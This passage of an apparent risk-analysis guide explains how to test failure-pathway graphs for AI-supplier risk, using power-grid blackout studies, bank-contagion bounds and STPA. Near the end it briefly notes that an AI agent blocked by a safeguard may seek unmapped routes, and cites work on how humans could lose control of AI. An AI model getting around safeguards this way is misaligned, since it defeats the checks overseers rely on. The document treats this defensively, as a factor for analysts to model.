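### A second team and a second spreading rule

A second team should build its own graph using the same question, harm and definition of an arrow, without seeing the first team's diagram. The results fail the test if the two graphs lead to different recommendations.

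The number of shared arrows is harder to interpret. Two teams that each chose 11 of the 56 possible arrows at random would share about two. If they share eight, the analyst can use a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, which gives a total of 11 × 11/8, or about 15 arrows. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one would still be missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently, but teams that read the same articles will tend to miss the same arrows.

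A weaker version of this test is to have a second person copy the arrows from a finished diagram. Saklad and colleagues did this and found close agreement, which shows that people can read a diagram reliably, but not that they would draw the same one from scratch.

If the analysis includes a cascade, the analyst should repeat it with every spreading rule that the evidence allows, to check that the resulting advice holds under each. Advice to give each firm a fifth link would fail this test, because independent transmission and a threshold rule led to opposite conclusions in the earlier example. Strengthening the most fragile firms would probably pass, since those firms spread failures under both rules.

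### Predicting events the model has not seen

To test a model's predictions, the analyst withholds some of the events, fits the model to the rest and uses it to predict the withheld ones. Szymanski and colleagues, for example, could have fitted their model of global risks to the first ten years of their data and predicted the last three. A model fails the test if it predicts no better than a model without arrows that uses only each event's usual frequency.

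Catastrophes are too rare for a network's predictions to be tested directly against outcomes. The network in the payment example gives a 0.082 probability of a simultaneous failure each year, while a rival model that ignores the shared cause gives 0.055. If the network were right, the ministry would need nearly 500 years of records before it could expect the evidence to favour the network over the rival by 20 to 1.

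Testing an intermediate step takes far less data. The network implies that many firms will rely on about 75 percent of flawed releases, while the rival model implies 50 percent, so about 24 flawed releases would be enough to reach the same odds. These could come from many developers and include releases whose flaws engineers found before anything failed. Passing this test would support the lower part of the graph, but it would not test the step from a failure to a prolonged loss.

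### Graph measures and power-grid physics

Electrical engineers can compare graph measures with a model of how current flows. In many graph models, the load of a failed node moves to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, the current redistributes over all routes according to Kirchhoff's laws, so a failure can overload a distant line and reduce the load on a neighbouring one.

To find out how much this matters, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 41 power networks in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* Forty were areas of the eastern North American grid with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and one was a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes in five ways: at random, or starting with the nodes that had the most links, had the highest betweenness, carried the most power or carried the least power.

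They then compared the size of the simulated blackout with two measures calculated from the graph alone. These were the average path length and the connectivity loss, meaning the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The blackout model recalculated the currents after each failure, disconnected overloaded lines and cut demand where supply fell short.

Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72 percent, compared with 20 percent for random nodes and 5 percent for the nodes that carried the least power. These results contradicted a 2009 graph model by J.-W. Wang and L.-L. Rong, who had argued that attacks on nodes with little load could cause disproportionately large failures. Their work had attracted attention from government and the press.

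Connectivity loss was only a mild guide to the blackout in an individual simulation:

| How the researchers chose nodes | Correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size |
|---|---|
| Most links | 0.621 |
| Most power carried | 0.551 |
| Least power carried | 0.288 |
| At random | 0.210 |
| Highest betweenness | 0.138 |
| All simulations | 0.477 |

The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss explains about 23 percent of the variation in blackout size. Many failures that cut off less than 10 percent of connections still produced very large blackouts. Which attack was worst also depended on the measure. Attacks on nodes with high betweenness had the greatest effect on path length, attacks on nodes with many links caused the most connectivity loss, and attacks on the nodes carrying the most power caused the largest blackouts.

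The graph measures did correctly show that targeted attacks do more damage than random failures, and Hines and colleagues conclude that protecting substations with many links, high betweenness or heavy traffic is probably cost-effective. Their blackout model also simplifies the physics, and the study compares the two kinds of model without testing either against real blackouts.

Researchers can run a similar comparison for AI agents by measuring what real agents do. The graph formula in ValueFlow explained only about 12 percent of the variance. No equation predicts where customers' requests will go when an AI provider fails, but an analyst could look at where they went during past outages and check whether the graph would have identified the services that became overloaded.

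### How much contagion adds to bank losses

Banks can fail because others fail to repay them or because the same shock hits them all. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013; journal version 2015) estimates how much the links between banks add to expected losses.

In one of their examples, a bank at the center of the network has assets of 150. It owes 100 to outside creditors and 10 to each of four smaller banks, so its net worth is 10. Each smaller bank has a net worth of 5. If the central bank's assets fall by 80, it can repay only half its debts, and each smaller bank loses 5, which uses up its net worth but does not make it default. Any larger shock makes all five banks default.

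To isolate the effect of such links, Glasserman and Young compared each network with a version in which they had cut every link between banks but kept each bank's net worth the same. They applied the same shocks to both and derived an upper limit:

expected losses with links / expected losses without links ≤ 1 + δ/(1 − β)

Here δ is the average probability that a shock to a bank's own outside assets makes it default, weighted by the size of those assets. β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks. The limit holds for any pattern of links and when shocks hit several banks at once, but it does not cover shock distributions with very fat tails.

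Glasserman and Young estimated β at 0.43 using data from a European stress test in 2011. With δ no higher than 1 percent, the links add at most 1.75 percent to expected losses. Even if bankruptcy increased each shortfall by half, the links would add at most 4.2 percent. The data did not include what each bank owed other banks, so the researchers assumed that each bank owed other banks as much as they owed it.

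Duarte and Jones (2017), in *Empirical Network Contagion for U.S. Financial Institutions*, later applied the same upper limit to each period from 2002 to 2016. This limit was negligible before 2008 and after 2012 but reached 25 percent in early 2009. They attribute the difference mainly to much higher default probabilities. With β still at 0.43, δ would have to be about 14 percent to produce that figure. Actual contagion could have been much smaller than the limit, but a calm year still gives little information about a crisis.

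Both studies use a spreading rule under which a bank passes on losses only after it defaults. *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico, 2016) compares five rules and proves that this one gives the lowest losses for every network and every shock. In the example with a shock of 80, the owners of the bank at the center of the network lose 10, its outside creditors lose 50 and the four smaller banks lose 20. These losses add up to 80, so the rule distributes the losses without increasing them. Glasserman and Young find some amplification because they also count missed payments between banks as losses.

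DebtRank, which lets distress spread before any bank defaults, estimates higher losses than models in which losses spread only after a default. Visentin and colleagues confirmed this with data on the 50 largest listed European banks. The distinction matters because, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, about two thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty credit risk in the financial crisis came from falling market values and only a third from defaults.

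An analyst of AI suppliers can make the same comparison with a disconnected network. If cutting the links between payment firms hardly reduces the simulated losses, the ministry should deal with the shared supplier first. The percentages for banks do not apply to payment firms, because a bank's published capital shows how large a loss it can absorb, while payment firms publish no similar figure for how long they can operate without an AI model.

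### Limits specific to AI

Power grids and banks change slowly enough for last year's map to be useful, but AI capabilities can change between one map and the next. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had reached 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. By September 2026, Epoch AI had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated. An arrow left out because no model could carry out a step may therefore need to be added within months, so a graph should list the capabilities that would make it out of date.

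People also respond to safeguards. Suppose longer testing halves the probability of a flaw but makes firms trust the model more. If the probability of reliance rose to 0.95 under pressure and 0.5 without pressure, the probability of a failure would be 0.050 instead of 0.041, and testing would lose about a fifth of its benefit. People can also become more cautious as risk grows. Duarte and Jones found that financial institutions reduced their exposure to one another in 2008 as defaults became more likely. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Kolt and colleagues cite algorithms that influence the house prices they predict.

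If a safeguard blocks one route to a goal, an AI agent may also respond by trying others, including some that the analyst never drew. This makes a missing arrow more dangerous than the random errors in Borgatti and colleagues' simulations, because the agent's search will favour whichever routes remain open. An analyst who recommends a safeguard should list who or what could get around it, add those responses to the graph and repeat the calculation.

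None of these checks reveals a pathway through nodes that nobody has thought of, but after each incident the analyst can record whether the latest graph published beforehand contained the route it took. If six of the last 20 incidents took a route missing from the graph, readers should distrust any claim that every pathway is blocked. This rate would still be weak evidence about catastrophes, which may develop differently from common incidents.

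Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, where early restrictions can work even when officials know little, and later ones may come too late. A graph that fails some tests can still support a cheap or reversible measure, such as a trial with a few firms.

### Danger without a failure

A failure graph shows how one failure leads to another. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the control-loop method mentioned earlier, also covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. The analyst then maps who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, the analyst identifies when each control action would be unsafe because it is missing, inappropriate, badly timed, or applied for too short or too long, and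 finally looks for what could cause this.

In the payment example, the regulator is a controller of the developer's release process. Suppose the developer updates its model every week, but the regulator needs a month to examine a version. The developer reports accurately and the regulator's tests work, but the regulator always approves a version that firms have already replaced. The pathway graph contains no node for this problem because nothing has failed. An analyst using STPA would find it by comparing the regulator's understanding of the model with the model in use.

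Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, turned the method into prompts for finding ways people could lose control of an AI system. The prompts cover the controller, the process it controls, and the sensors, actuators and delays between them. They demonstrated the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

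Their framework covers a simple control system in operation but does not yet fully address systems that have several AI agents, modify their own training, or lack a single controller. They leave open whether it could apply to superintelligence. STPA also produces scenarios without probabilities. An analyst can use it to find missing nodes, such as "regulator examines an outdated version", and add them to the pathway graph.

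### What to publish

Readers can repeat these tests only if the analyst publishes enough detail. The table gives a minimum, with examples of what the ministry's analyst might write:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision, the harm and the period covered | Choice among three measures; card payments stop for three days or more; the next 12 months |
| Definitions of nodes and arrows, with AND and OR conditions | F needs both D and M; a positive arrow means that an increase in the cause raises the effect |
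| Evidence for each arrow, and reasons for disputed omissions | M→S comes from five interviews; the graph omits H→G because the failure has already alerted the regulator |
| The source and range of every number | Reliance under pressure after moving firms: best guess 0.3, range 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The spreading rule and the alternatives tried | Independent transmission and thresholds give opposite advice on a fifth link |
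| Results of every test, including failures | R's betweenness ranges from 0 to 24; moving firms is the better measure only below 0.4 |
| Likely responses to each measure | Longer testing may make firms rely on the model more |
| What would make the graph out of date | A new model version, or an incident by a route that the graph lacks |

The analyst should also publish the nodes, arrows and weights as a data file, along with the code. A critic who doubts G→R could then delete that arrow and see within minutes which conclusions change.
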